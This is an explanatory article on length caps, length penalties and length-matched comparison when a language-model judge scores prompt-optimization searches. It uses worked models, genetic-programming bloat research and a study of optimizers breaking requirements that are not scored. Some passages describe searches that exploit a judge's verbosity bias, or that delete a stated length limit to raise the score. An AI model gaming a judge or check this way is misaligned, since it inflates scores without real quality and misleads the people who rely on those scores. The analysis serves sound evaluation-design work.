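# Length caps, length penalties and length-matched comparison when a language-model judge scores the search

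## What the judge scores, what is counted, and why length grows

In automatic prompt optimization, a program rewrites the instructions given to a language model, runs the model with each new version, and keeps the versions whose results score best. If a task has an answer key, the program can check the model's answers against it. Essays, advice and role-play have no key, so the program usually relies on a judge, a second language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Some judges favour long text more than its content justifies, so the search can raise scores by making text longer. Designers counter this with rules on length, whose effect depends on which text the judge is given, which length the rule counts, and how the particular judge responds to length.

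### The optimization loop

*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that starts with a basic prompt and three sample questions, which a model answers. The optimizer, which proposes new prompts, is another language model. It reads the current best prompt and its answers, then writes a revised prompt. The first model answers the same three questions with the revised prompt, and the judge compares the new answers with the old ones. The search keeps the prompt with the winning answers as the current best. In the main experiments, the search ran for ten rounds with eight model calls per round and cost about $0.15 per dataset.

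The judge in this loop reads only the answers, not the prompts that produced them. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, withhold the prompts so that the judge assesses each prompt by its output. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) uses the same arrangement, with a judge that compares the outputs of two prompts on the same input. The judging template in *UPA* (2026), another prompt search, supplies the question, the requirements and two responses. It includes a warning against favouring whichever response comes first, but none about length. A prompt's length can therefore raise its score only through the answers it produces, whereas the judge sees the length of an answer directly.

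Much of the evidence on prompt optimization comes from searches without a judge of this kind. Of the five earlier optimizers that Xiang and colleagues compare with their own, four score against a benchmark metric, and the fifth, TextGrad, uses a judge that also has the correct answers. This matters for length because added words lower the score under both exact match, which gives credit only when the answer is identical to the key, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports an example from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. After an accepted edit told the model to include qualifiers and attached phrases, the answers grew longer and scored lower on exact match and F1. A judge does not impose this penalty, and growth that appears under exact match must have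 some cause other than a judge's preference for length.

### Prompt length and response length

Prompt length and response length grow for different reasons. Prompt length is the number of tokens in the instructions and examples the model receives, and response length is the number of tokens it writes back.

Prompts grow because an optimizer looks at a few failures, writes a rule against each, and seldom deletes an old rule. *ESPO* (2026) calls the result prompt bloat. It reports that prompts from GEPA, an optimizer that revises prompts after reflecting on logged attempts, averaged 1.87 times the length of ESPO's own and were less accurate. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), most of the gain on HotpotQA came early, and the prompt kept growing after the score had levelled off. Singhal and colleagues record growth to 14.7 times the starting length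 under TextGrad. This growth doesn't require a judge that favors long text, since the judge, if there is one, does not see the prompt.

A longer prompt does not reliably get better scores from a judge either. *Textual User Taste* (2026) tested seven prompt versions in a system that writes user profiles for a recommender, and had judges score the output. The longest prompt scored highest on factuality and coherence, but a shorter one scored highest on specificity.

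Limiting the length of a prompt does not limit the length of the response, or vice versa. A ten-word prompt can ask for an essay, and a two-thousand-word prompt can ask for a yes or no. Similarly, a limit on one part of a response does not limit the rest. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran three optimizers on HotpotQA with exact match as the score. The starting prompt told the model to return a structured record and keep its answer field to 20 words. When Han and Kim allowed up to 1,024 tokens of output, the field kept to its limit about as well after optimization as before. But the 90th percentile of total response length, which nine in ten responses do not exceed, rose from 85 tokens to 235 with TextGrad, 303 with GEPA and 355 with MIPROv2. The optimized prompts had led the model to write out its reasoning before the record, and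 the 20-word limit did not cover that text.

### Tokens, words, characters and hidden reasoning

Papers measure length in tokens, words or characters. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of a word, and the exact count depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses a rough conversion of four characters to a token where exact counts were missing. The instruction "Keep the answer to at most 20 words." has 8 words and 36 characters including spaces, or about 9 tokens by that conversion.

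The same number sets a very different limit depending on the unit. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) reports that OPRO, an early optimizer, rejected prompts longer than 500 characters by default, and raises the limit to 5,000 in its own experiments. Five hundred characters is only about 125 tokens. Singhal and colleagues also measure prompts in characters, while Han and Kim count words in the answer field and tokens in the response. Each unit also has its own loophole. For example, a program that splits text at spaces counts a long hyphenated chain as one word.

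Reasoning models write out intermediate work before the answer, and many services hide that work from the reader. A judge that receives only the visible answer cannot score the hidden work, yet that work can use up the same output allowance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched off reasoning in seven judge models, partly because it could use up the output budget and cut off the verdict. A token limit on total output may therefore truncate a short answer that follows long reasoning. A word limit on the visible answer does not limit the reasoning.

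### Why longer text scores higher

A longer answer can win because it contains a step or a caveat that the shorter one lacks, in which case a careful human reader would prefer it too. It can also win because the judge favours length itself, which is called verbosity bias. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews evidence for both explanations. In one analysis, researchers split a judge's win rate into a part independent of length and a part that varies with the amount of information in the text, and attributed the advantage of long answers mainly to information. In other work, with GPT-4 as the scorer, long answers tended to win even when they were wrong.

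*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the bias by comparing models' choices with people's. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were given pairs of conversations between which people had already chosen. The models usually agreed with people who had picked the longer conversation and often disagreed with people who had picked the shorter. A measure based on that gap, which is zero when a model agrees equally often in both cases, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Both models have long been superseded, but the comparison with human choices is still useful. People in that dataset also tended to prefer longer answers, so a judge's preference for length is a bias only where it exceeds theirs.

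Soumik separated content from length with two sets of constructed pairs, which he gave to five judges between April and June 2025. In the 50 expansion pairs, a model lengthened a short answer from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, so neither version deserved to win. Soumik scored each judge by the share of pairs in which it chose the longer text minus the share in which it chose the shorter, so zero means no overall preference for either length. In the 25 truncation pairs, he cut a full answer of about 485 words at a sentence boundary to about 182, so the longer, complete text deserved to win. He also repeated the test with two more elaborate judging prompts. The first called for step-by-step analysis before the verdict. With the second, which added a scoring rubric to that analysis, he ran each pair in both orders.

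| Judge | Lean to longer text, plain prompt | With step-by-step analysis | With analysis and rubric | Complete answer preferred, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

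With the plain prompt, three judges preferred the padded text, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version. All five nearly always chose the longer text when it was the complete one, so content affected every judge's choices. The judging prompt mattered almost as much as the model. When the prompt required analysing the answers first, GPT-4o clearly preferred the longer version and Claude leaned towards it.

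The samples are small. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs in fifty, and GPT-4o's −0.04 is a net difference of two. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, which is a fair way to compute the measure but means that the longer text was not always the padded one. The gap between Llama and Claude is too wide for these details to explain, but they make the exact values less reliable.

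A length preference of this size makes the text grow during a search. If a judge never declares a tie, a score of +0.40 means that it picks the longer text 70% of the time. Suppose that in ten rounds the optimizer offers five longer answers and five shorter ones, each equal in merit to the answer it challenges. On average the judge accepts 3.5 of the longer ones and 1.5 of the shorter ones, so the text grows without getting better. At −0.12 it accepts 2.2 longer and 2.8 shorter answers, and the text slowly shrinks. Xiang and colleagues compare each pair of answers four times in random order. They concede that some bias remains but argue that it does not affect the overall trend, because each verdict only guides the next round. That argument holds for errors that vary in direction, but not for a length preference, which favors the same direction every round.

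The main evidence against a large effect comes from Norman and colleagues, who tested 21 judges, including Soumik's five, on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues warn that this result rests on a single judging prompt and does not prove that the bias is gone. Ordinary answer pairs also differ in quality, which can hide a mild preference for length. Soumik's pairs hold content roughly constant, which is closer to the later rounds of a search, when a candidate and its challenger are about equally good and length may decide the judge's choice. The low correlations are therefore more reassuring for someone ranking models on a benchmark than for someone running an optimizer against a judge for many rounds.

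Reward models, which are trained to output a score rather than prompted for one, vary in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school mathematics problems. A model based on DeBERTa picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. Skywork-Qwen-8B did better when the correct solution was concise, picking it 84.9% of the time, compared with 71.0% when it was verbose.

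A length rule must therefore suit the judge. A penalty strong enough to offset Llama's preference for longer answers could push a search judged by Claude Sonnet 4 towards incomplete answers, and changing the judging prompt can make a well-set penalty wrong. It is sensible to test the judge on padded and truncated pairs, with the exact judging prompt the search will use, before choosing a rule.

### Four ways to write length into the objective

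A hard cap sets a maximum length, and the search cuts, rejects or scores at zero any candidate that exceeds it, as OPRO did with prompts over 500 characters. A length penalty subtracts λ from the score for each unit of length, or it can be put in words, as when *CROP* (2026) asks for feedback that shortens the response "by only few words". In length-matched comparison, the judge compares two texts only when their lengths are about equal. A stated limit puts the length in the instruction itself, such as "at most 300 words", and a later check measures adherence, meaning how closely the response keeps to the limit.

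## Where the best length lies under each rule

A search drifts towards whatever length scores highest, and each of the four rules affects that drift differently.

### The rules as formulas

Let J be the judge's score for a candidate and ℓ the candidate's length. With no length rule, the search looks for the candidate with the largest J.

| Rule | What the search does | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
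| Hard cap | Maximizes J among candidates with ℓ ≤ C | C, the maximum length |
| Length penalty | Maximizes J − λℓ | λ, the price of one unit of length |
| Length-matched comparison | Replaces the current best only with a candidate that has a higher J and differs in length by no more than a fraction δ | δ, the tolerance |
| Stated limit | Maximizes J among instructions whose responses exceed L no more often than a share α of the time | L, the limit, and α, the share of violations allowed |

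A judge that only picks the better of two texts doesn't produce a value of J. Its verdicts are enough for a cap, a matched comparison or a stated limit, but a penalty has to be subtracted from a number, such as the share of comparisons a candidate wins.

### A judge that rewards every extra word

The following example is a model, not a measurement, and no experiment produced its numbers. Let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words. The content of the answer is worth 10(1 − e^(−x)) points, which rises quickly and then levels off below 10. The first hundred words supply 6.3 points, the next hundred 2.3 and the third 0.9. The judge adds half a point per hundred words because of its verbosity bias, while the reader loses half a point per hundred words in time and patience:

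Judge's score: J(x) = 10(1 − e^(−x)) + 0.5x

Reader's value: V(x) = 10(1 − e^(−x)) − 0.5x

The best length for the reader is where the content added by one more word equals the effort of reading it. There, 10e^(−x) = 0.5, so x = ln 20, or almost exactly 300 words.

| Words | Judge's score | Reader's value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| 300 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 12.4 | 7.4 |
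| 1,000 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

The judge's score always rises with length because its slope, 10e^(−x) + 0.5, is positive everywhere. An optimizer can therefore raise the score whenever it can propose a longer answer. Up to 300 words, the added length also helps the reader. Between 500 and 1,000 words, the judge's score rises by 2.6 points, of which 2.5 come from the bias. At 2,000 words, the judge rates the answer higher than any shorter one, although it is worth nothing to the reader.

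### The effect of a hard cap

The judge's score keeps rising with length, so the highest-scoring answer under a cap is always the longest one allowed. A cap of 500 words gives 500-word answers, worth 7.4 to the reader, and a cap of 300 gives 300-word answers, worth 8.0. A cap works well only if the designer already knows the right length, because the search will fill any extra words allowed as a safety margin.

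The same cap may do nothing with a different judge. If the judge penalized length as much as the reader does, its score would already peak at 300 words, below the 500-word cap. A cap also can't correct a judge that gives its highest scores to answers that are too short.

In the model so far, the search controls length exactly. In practice, an instruction produces answers of varying length. Suppose the lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 words, and any answer over 300 words scores zero. If the instruction aims at 300 words, half the answers score zero. The average score is highest when the target is about 252 words, where fewer than 1% of answers run over. The margin is wide because an overrun loses about 11 points, while ten more words in a typical answer gain little more than a tenth of a point. If the program cuts long answers at 300 words instead of scoring them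 zero, an overrun loses no points in this model, so leaving a margin has no benefit.

### The effect of a length penalty

A penalty of λ per hundred words changes the objective to 10(1 − e^(−x)) + 0.5x − λx. The slope of this objective is zero when 10e^(−x) = λ − 0.5, which gives

x = ln(10 / (λ − 0.5)).

The formula has a solution only when λ is greater than 0.5. At or below that value, the penalty never outweighs the judge's bias, so the search still has no stopping length. At λ = 1 it settles at 300 words, and at λ = 2 it settles at 190. When λ is 10.5 or more, even the first word loses more to the penalty than it adds to the score, so the best answer is empty.

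The settling length is most sensitive to the penalty λ when λ is just above the judge's bias. It falls from 691 words at λ = 0.51 to 530 at 0.55 and 461 at 0.6. A designer who starts with a tiny penalty and raises it in small steps may see no effect at first and then a sudden one.

The right λ is the judge's bias toward length plus the value the reader loses to length, which here is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Subtracting this penalty from the judge's score gives exactly the reader's value. We can measure the bias by padding answers and recording how much the score rises per hundred added words. Testing the judge can't tell us the reader's loss, because that depends on a decision about how much brevity is worth.

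A second task needs more explanation, with content worth 10(1 − e^(−x/3)). The first hundred words supply only 2.8 points, and useful material continues for much longer. The best length under a penalty is now 3 ln((10/3) / (λ − 0.5)), which at λ = 1 is about 569 words, where the reader's value also peaks. A 300-word cap stops the answer when its content is worth 6.3 points, compared with 8.5 at 569 words.

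| Rule | Length, first task | Reader's value, first task | Length, second task | Reader's value, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 300 words | 300 | 8.0 | 300 | 4.8 |
| Cap of 500 words | 500 | 7.4 | 500 | 5.6 |
| λ = 1 | 300 | 8.0 | 569 | 5.7 |
| λ = 2 | 190 | 7.6 | 240 | 4.3 |

A single value of λ can thus suit tasks that need different lengths, which a single cap cannot do. This advantage depends on the judge using its scale consistently. If the judge halved all its scores, answers to the first task would shrink from 300 words to 190, just as they would if λ doubled.

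A length penalty also depends on the judge's bias staying constant. If the bias on the first task fell from 0.5 to zero, λ = 1 would give 230-word answers. If it rose to 1, the same penalty would no longer limit length at all. A new judging prompt can cause such a shift, as it did with GPT-4o in Soumik's tests, but a cap would still limit length.

### Matching lengths before comparing

When two answers have the same length, the judge's length bias adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. Suppose two 300-word answers have content worth 9.5 and 9.0 points. The judge adds 1.5 points to each, so the better one wins by the correct margin, 11.0 to 10.5. If the weaker answer had 400 words, the judge would add 2.0 points to it and the two would tie at 11.0.

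Under exact matching, the search improves content at whatever length it starts from and never tests whether a longer or shorter answer would serve the reader better. A search that begins at 150 words stays at 150, so the designer has to choose the starting length by some other means. Exact matching also cancels the judge's length bonus only if the judge adds the same bonus to every text of a given length. If the judge favours lists or headings, for example, equal word counts will not remove that preference.

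Exact length matches are hard to produce, so a practical rule needs some tolerance, which leaves room for the judge's bias toward longer answers. Suppose a new answer may be up to 10% longer than the current best. Each longer answer that wins becomes the reference for the next round, so the growth compounds. Over ten rounds, a 300-word answer can grow by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6, to 778 words. Even if half the challengers are shorter and the judge rejects them all, the other five can take the answer to 483 words. Over ten rounds, a 5% tolerance allows growth by a factor of 1.6, and a 2% tolerance by a factor of 1.2.

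The designer can stop this drift by measuring the tolerance from a fixed length instead of from the length of the current best answer. With a fixed reference of 300 words and a 10% tolerance, no answer may exceed 330 words, however many rounds the search runs. The judge can still favour longer answers within that limit.

### Aiming below a stated limit

A stated limit acts through the instruction, so it controls length only as well as the model follows it. If responses vary around an average of m words with a standard deviation of s, and their lengths follow a bell curve, about 5% of them exceed a limit of L when

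m = L − 1.645s.

For a limit of 300 words and a spread of 20 words, the average must be 267. Aiming at 300 would put half the responses over the limit. In the first task, a 267-word answer is worth only 0.03 points less than a 300-word one. With a spread of 60 words, the average has to fall to 201, and the loss grows to about 0.35 points. A model that keeps closely to its target length can therefore write more useful answers under the same limit.

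The length requested in the instruction can differ from the limit used in the check. A designer who wants few responses above 300 words can ask for about 267 and check at 300. If the model tends to overshoot, the designer has to ask for less.

The search must also use the check to reject instructions whose answers exceed the limit too often. The judge in the model gives 10.6 to a 267-word answer and 12.4 to a 500-word one, so an optimizer that is allowed to edit the whole instruction can raise its score by deleting the limit. Reporting adherence only after the search has finished does not prevent this.

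### What a fixed price per token cannot select

In the two tasks above, each extra word adds less than the one before, so the designer can get any length by choosing the right λ. For instance, a penalty of about 0.57 per hundred words reproduces the 500-word cap on the first task. With some prompts, returns don't diminish this way, since a set of instructions may help little until the last one is added.

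Suppose a search finds three prompts of 100, 200 and 300 tokens, which score 70, 74 and 82. These numbers are also invented, and the argument is the same whether the scores come from an answer key or a judge. The table shows each score after the penalty.

| λ per token | 100-token prompt | 200-token prompt | 300-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 74 | 82 |
| 0.03 | 67 | 68 | 73 |
| 0.06 | 64 | 62 | 64 |
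| 0.09 | 61 | 56 | 55 |

The length penalty never selects the 200-token prompt. That prompt scores 4 points more than the 100-token prompt but uses 100 more tokens, so it ranks higher only if λ is below 0.04. It scores 8 points less than the 300-token prompt but uses 100 fewer tokens, so it ranks higher only if λ is above 0.08. No value of λ meets both conditions. As λ rises past 0.06, the choice jumps from 300 tokens to 100. A cap of 250 tokens rules out the 300-token prompt and selects the 200-token one.

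The middle prompt is a reasonable choice for someone with room for only 250 tokens. It lies on the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both score and length. A linear length penalty doesn't select it because its score is below the straight line between its neighbours, which is at 76 for a length of 200 tokens.

This limitation applies to any optimizer that penalizes length at a constant rate. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager et al., 2025) does this with prompts scored by exact match. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager et al., 2026) instead searches for a Pareto front, partly because a suitable weight is hard to choose in advance.

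A Chebyshev utility, which Büssing and colleagues mention among the ways to combine several objectives, can also select the middle prompt. It ranks each candidate by its worst shortfall from the best value on any objective, instead of by a weighted sum. The best values among the three prompts are 82 points and 100 tokens. The shortest prompt scores 12 points below the best, the middle one scores 8 points below and uses 100 extra tokens, and the longest uses 200 extra tokens. If each extra token counts as 0.08 points, their worst shortfalls are 12, 8 and 16, so the middle prompt ranks first.

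### Earlier evidence from genetic programming

Genetic programming, a kind of automatic search, ran into uncontrolled length long before prompt optimization did. It keeps a population of computer programs and gives each a fitness score for how well it performs a task. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents, and crossover replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of another. From the early 1990s, researchers noticed that programs in many runs suddenly began to grow without performing better. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *GP Theory and its Applications*, call this bloat and define it as growth without a significant return in fitness, so growth that a problem requires does not count.

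Fitness in these experiments usually came from test cases, with no judge to favour long programs. One explanation for bloat is that, beyond a certain size, there are more long programs than short ones at any level of fitness, so the search finds long ones more often. The same is plausibly true of prompts, because a designer or an optimizer can repeat or qualify an instruction in many ways without changing the score. This would help explain why prompts grow even when they are scored by exact match.

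#### The size equation

Poli, Langdon and McPhee also give an equation for average size. If crossover removes as much material as it inserts on average, the expected average size in the next generation is the sum of each size multiplied by the probability of selecting a program of that size. For example, suppose half the candidate texts have 200 words and half have 400. If selection picks the longer ones 70% of the time, the expected average rises from 300 words to 340 in one generation.

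The equation implies that, under this kind of crossover, average size changes only if selection favours some sizes over others. But a language-model optimizer adds more than it removes, so a prompt can grow even when selection is neutral about length. A penalty that only cancels the judge's length preference may then be too weak.

#### Parsimony pressure

In genetic programming, the length penalty is called parsimony pressure. The search replaces each program's fitness f with f − cℓ, where ℓ is the program's size and c plays the role of λ. Poli, Langdon and McPhee report the same two failures as in the worked example. When c is too small, programs still bloat, and when it is too large, fitness barely affects selection and the search settles on tiny, useless programs. Good values of c depend heavily on the problem and the search settings. Poli and colleagues also advise using the original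 fitness to recognize a solution and stop the run, since the penalized score is only for guiding selection. This also makes sense with a judge, because a designer who sees only the penalized score cannot tell an improvement in content from a reduction in length.

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived a way to set the coefficient automatically. In each generation the search computes

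c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ),

the covariance of size and fitness divided by the variance of size. This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. After the search subtracts cℓ from every program's fitness, the covariance between size and the adjusted fitness is Cov(ℓ, f) − c Var(ℓ), which equals zero. Selection then has no overall tendency to favour larger or smaller programs, and the average size stays near its starting value.

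Poli, Langdon and McPhee show how closely a variant of the method could control program size in 500-generation runs on a standard logic problem. Average size followed a constant target of 150 nodes (the functions and inputs that make up a program), a target that rose by one node per generation, and a target that rose and fell in a wave. In other runs, programs grew freely until they reached 250 nodes, and the method then held them there.

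Applied to the judge in the worked example, this method would set c at about 1.09 per hundred words for three answers of 200, 300 and 400 words, close to the ideal penalty of 1. For answers of 50, 100 and 150 words, c would be about 4.3, because extra words add a lot of content at those lengths. The method cancels the value of that content along with the bias, so it keeps the answers too short. Like exact matching, it can hold length steady but can't find the right length, so the designer still has to supply a target.

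#### Size limits

In genetic programming, the way a search enforces a hard length cap affects the population it produces. One common method discards an oversized offspring and copies one of its parents into the population instead. Parents near the cap have more oversized offspring, so the search copies them more often and the population fills with programs near the cap. Poli, Langdon and McPhee recommend giving the oversized offspring a fitness of zero or trying the operation again. A prompt optimizer that draws on a population of prompts could have the same problem if it falls back on the current best whenever a candidate is too long, since prompts near the cap would gain extra copies without scoring higher.

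*The Effects of Size and Depth Limits on Tree Based Genetic Programming* (Crane and McPhee, 2005) tested limits enforced by giving a score of zero to any program that exceeded them. Every working program had the same fitness on the chosen problem, so size earned no direct reward. Crane and McPhee ran about 30 searches of 3,000 generations for each limit. Average program size rose quickly, then settled at a fairly constant level, with less variation around that level under tighter limits.

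Some of the limits applied to depth, the number of steps from the top of a branching program to its furthest end, rather than to the total number of nodes. A depth limit of 17 permits a program of 262,143 nodes, but the average size settled at about 42 nodes, and the largest of nearly 100 million programs had 341. A limit that seems loose can therefore confine a search to a small part of the range of sizes it permits.

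A depth limit also failed to control program size reliably. With a limit of 23, average size normally settled at about 70 nodes, but in one run it reached about 50,000, and some programs exceeded 3.7 million. That run took about eight hours instead of five minutes. Crane and McPhee traced the growth to chance events early in the run that filled the population with unusually bushy programs. They tentatively recommend limiting size directly. Limits on text call for the same caution, as Han and Kim's 20-word answer field showed.

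Poli, Langdon and McPhee suggest setting the size limit by estimating the smallest program that could solve the problem and adding a margin of perhaps 50% to 200%. That advice suits a search in which extra size doesn't raise the score. If the judge rewards length, answers will grow to fill the margin. In the first task of the worked example, adding 50% to 200% to the ideal 300 words gives answers of 450 to 900 words, and at 900 words the reader's value has fallen from 8.0 to 5.5.

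Genetic programming also had a counterpart to loose matching. Mutation changes part of a single program, and in 1993 Kinnear proposed a mutation operator that prevents the offspring from being more than 15% deeper than its parent. Poli, Langdon and McPhee list it among the methods that may help control size. Since each offspring can become a parent, depth could quadruple in ten generations if each one used the full 15%.

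Limits can even speed up growth at first. In *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, Dignum and Poli (2008) compared searches with caps of 75, 100, 125 and 150 nodes and searches with no cap, averaging 100 runs of each. The most common program length was greater under tighter caps during the first 10 to 15 generations, before the caps began to restrict growth. They argue that a cap leads crossover to produce more very short programs. These rarely work, so selection favours long programs more strongly, and the population grows quickly to the limit. Dignum and Poli advise imposing the cap only when average program size passes a chosen threshold.

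This early rush probably wouldn't occur in prompt optimization, because a language model that rewrites a whole prompt doesn't usually produce the useless fragments the explanation depends on. A delayed cap would also let a judge that favours length reward padding from the first round. The early rush is still a reason to record length in every round, since a final prompt just under the cap doesn't show how quickly the search reached that length.

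## Hard caps on the response

A program can enforce a length cap while the model is writing, after the model has finished, or only when scoring the response. The choice determines what the judge reads and what feedback the optimizer gets when a response is too long.

### How a program enforces a cap

The simplest method is to set a token limit in the call to the model. The service stops the model at the limit, even in the middle of a sentence. The limit isn't part of the model's input unless the prompt also states it, so the model doesn't adjust its response to fit. A response that gives its answer early may still earn full marks after being cut off, but one that leaves the answer until the end loses it. The optimizer receives the score of the cut-off response, and it can't distinguish a low score caused by the cutoff from one caused by a wrong answer unless the program also reports that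 the response hit the limit.

Hard caps on response length vary widely. Han and Kim capped their question-answering model at 200 tokens. In *RLPE* (2026), which trains models to write prompts, the model that revises prompts for GEPA and TextGrad can write up to 32,768 tokens, which few revisions are likely to reach.

A program can instead let the model finish, then choose where to cut the text before the judge reads it. When an argument has to be shortened, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) closes any quotation that was cut through and adds a note marking the cut. But Soumik's five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to one that stopped early at a sentence boundary, so a prompt whose responses lose useful material will tend to score lower.

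Another method is to reject any response over the cap and ask the model again. If half of a prompt's responses fit, the program needs two attempts per accepted response on average, and if one in twenty fits, it needs twenty. The judge scores the prompt only on complete responses that fit within the cap. Unless the score also accounts for rejections, the search won't favor a prompt whose responses always fit, and the winning prompt may produce overlong responses when someone uses it without resampling.

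Scoring an overlong response zero penalizes the prompt equally whether the response is one word over the cap or ten times too long. The score therefore doesn't show the optimizer whether a revision has brought the length closer to the cap.

| Method | What the judge reads when a response runs over | What the optimizer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at a token limit | A fragment | The fragment's score |
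| Cut before judging | A fragment, perhaps with a mark at the cut | The fragment's score |
| Reject and resample | A different response that fits | The score of the response that fits |
| Score zero | Nothing | Zero, whatever the excess |

Some systems revise an overlong text instead. The debating system in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) uses a speech time controller and feedback from a simulated audience to revise a statement to fit its time limit. Revision keeps the statement complete but requires more model calls.

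### A search under a 200-token cap

Han and Kim tested whether optimizing one score makes responses less likely to meet requirements that the score doesn't measure. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, measures and tests before the main runs. They checked every response with code and used no judge.

Two of the three tasks, HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0, were question answering, both scored by exact match. Each SQuAD 2.0 question concerns a single passage. The starting prompt told the model to return only a structured record with an answer of at most 20 words, to reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the context was insufficient and, on HotpotQA, to cite the supporting paragraphs. None of these requirements counted towards the score. The third task, IFEval, tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

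GEPA and TextGrad revise a prompt after a language model has criticized its results. MIPROv2 drafts several instructions and, as Singhal and colleagues describe it, searches among them by Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next candidate to test. Han and Kim ran each optimizer three times on each task, for a total of 27 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed new prompts. Each run could call Haiku at most 500 times and tried between one and ten different prompts. The 200-token cap applied to both question-answering tasks, during the search and in the final test.

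Exact match on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 0.350 to between 0.720 and 0.780, while the IFEval score barely changed from 0.908. Exact match on HotpotQA also rose sharply, but many responses contained no answer. Han and Kim then retested the same HotpotQA prompts with a cap of 1,024 tokens.

| HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200-token cap | 0.193 | 0.536 | 0.406 | 0.517 |
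| Exact match, 1,024-token cap | 0.193 | 0.622 | 0.639 | 0.549 |
| Responses with no readable record, 200-token cap | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Responses with no readable record, 1,024-token cap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Responses that reason before the record, 1,024-token cap | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

The new prompts led the model to work through the question before writing the record, although almost all of them still contained the instruction to return only the record. Under the smaller cap, the model often ran out of tokens before it reached the answer. All 1,629 unreadable question-answering responses in the study were exactly 200 tokens long. Han and Kim did not store the reason each response ended, so they inferred truncation from the responses' length.

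Truncation also made compliance with the other requirements look worse than it was. The preregistered rules counted a response with no readable record as violating every requirement about its content. The rate of valid citations on HotpotQA therefore fell by 10.7 to 41.6 percentage points, and 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations were responses with no readable record. With the larger cap, the rate was slightly higher than under the starting prompt. A designer who saw only the results with the smaller cap might have rewritten the citation instruction when the problem was the token limit.

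The cap also changed which optimizer looked best. MIPROv2 had the lowest exact match of the three at 200 tokens and the highest at 1,024. It led GEPA by only 1.7 points at 1,024, and Han and Kim ran no significance tests on the second comparison, so the order of those two is uncertain. Still, MIPROv2 gained 23 points from the change in the cap alone, which shows that a tight limit can make a ranking of optimizers depend heavily on how much their prompts make the model write.

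### Why the search kept prompts that overran

The cap applied throughout the search, so truncated responses had already lowered these prompts' scores when the optimizers chose them. The optimizers still chose them because the prompts gained more on other questions than they lost to truncation. The scoring program searched the whole response for a record, so reasoning before the record did not lower the score as long as the record still fit within the cap.

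MIPROv2's prompts scored 0.639 when every response could finish, compared with 0.193 for the starting prompt. If truncation affected questions at random and every truncated answer scored zero, a prompt that scored 0.639 without truncation would stay ahead of the starting prompt until the cap cut off about 70% of its responses.

Reasoning before the record was probably not the only change that helped. With GEPA's prompts, 38.9% of responses reasoned first when they had enough tokens, and 27.5% produced no record under the 200-token cap. So at most about 11% of responses, or 51 of the 450 test questions, can have reasoned first and finished within the cap. Yet exact matches rose by about 103 among the 300 answerable questions, so at least about half the gain must have come from responses that went straight to the record. TextGrad's figures give a similar result. The new prompts may also have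 brought the wording of answers closer to the key, which would fit the large gain on SQuAD 2.0, where the cap cut off no answers. An optimizer accepts or rejects a whole prompt, so it can accept a harmful preamble along with a useful change in wording.

Han and Kim also used only answerable questions during optimization, and truncation affected those the least. A third of the HotpotQA test questions were unanswerable because the researchers had removed the supporting paragraphs. On these, GEPA's prompts produced the correct refusal 87.8% of the time with 1,024 tokens but only 32.7% of the time with 200. That difference accounts for about two-thirds of GEPA's truncated responses. On the answerable questions, the cap cut off at most about 14% of responses, so it lowered GEPA's scores during the search much less than the overall truncation rate of 27.5% suggests.

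With at most ten prompts per run, the optimizers had few chances to separate useful changes from wasteful ones. A longer search might have found prompts that asked for brief reasoning, or for none.

With exact match as the score, nine in ten responses stayed far below the larger cap. A judge that favours length would have lengthened responses further and could have pushed them up to the cap.

### Two gates against violations

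Han and Kim also tried two simple gates to keep the optimizers from violating the unscored requirements. They counted a gate as successful if it removed at least half the new violations and lowered the main score by no more than one point. Neither gate succeeded on the question-answering tasks.

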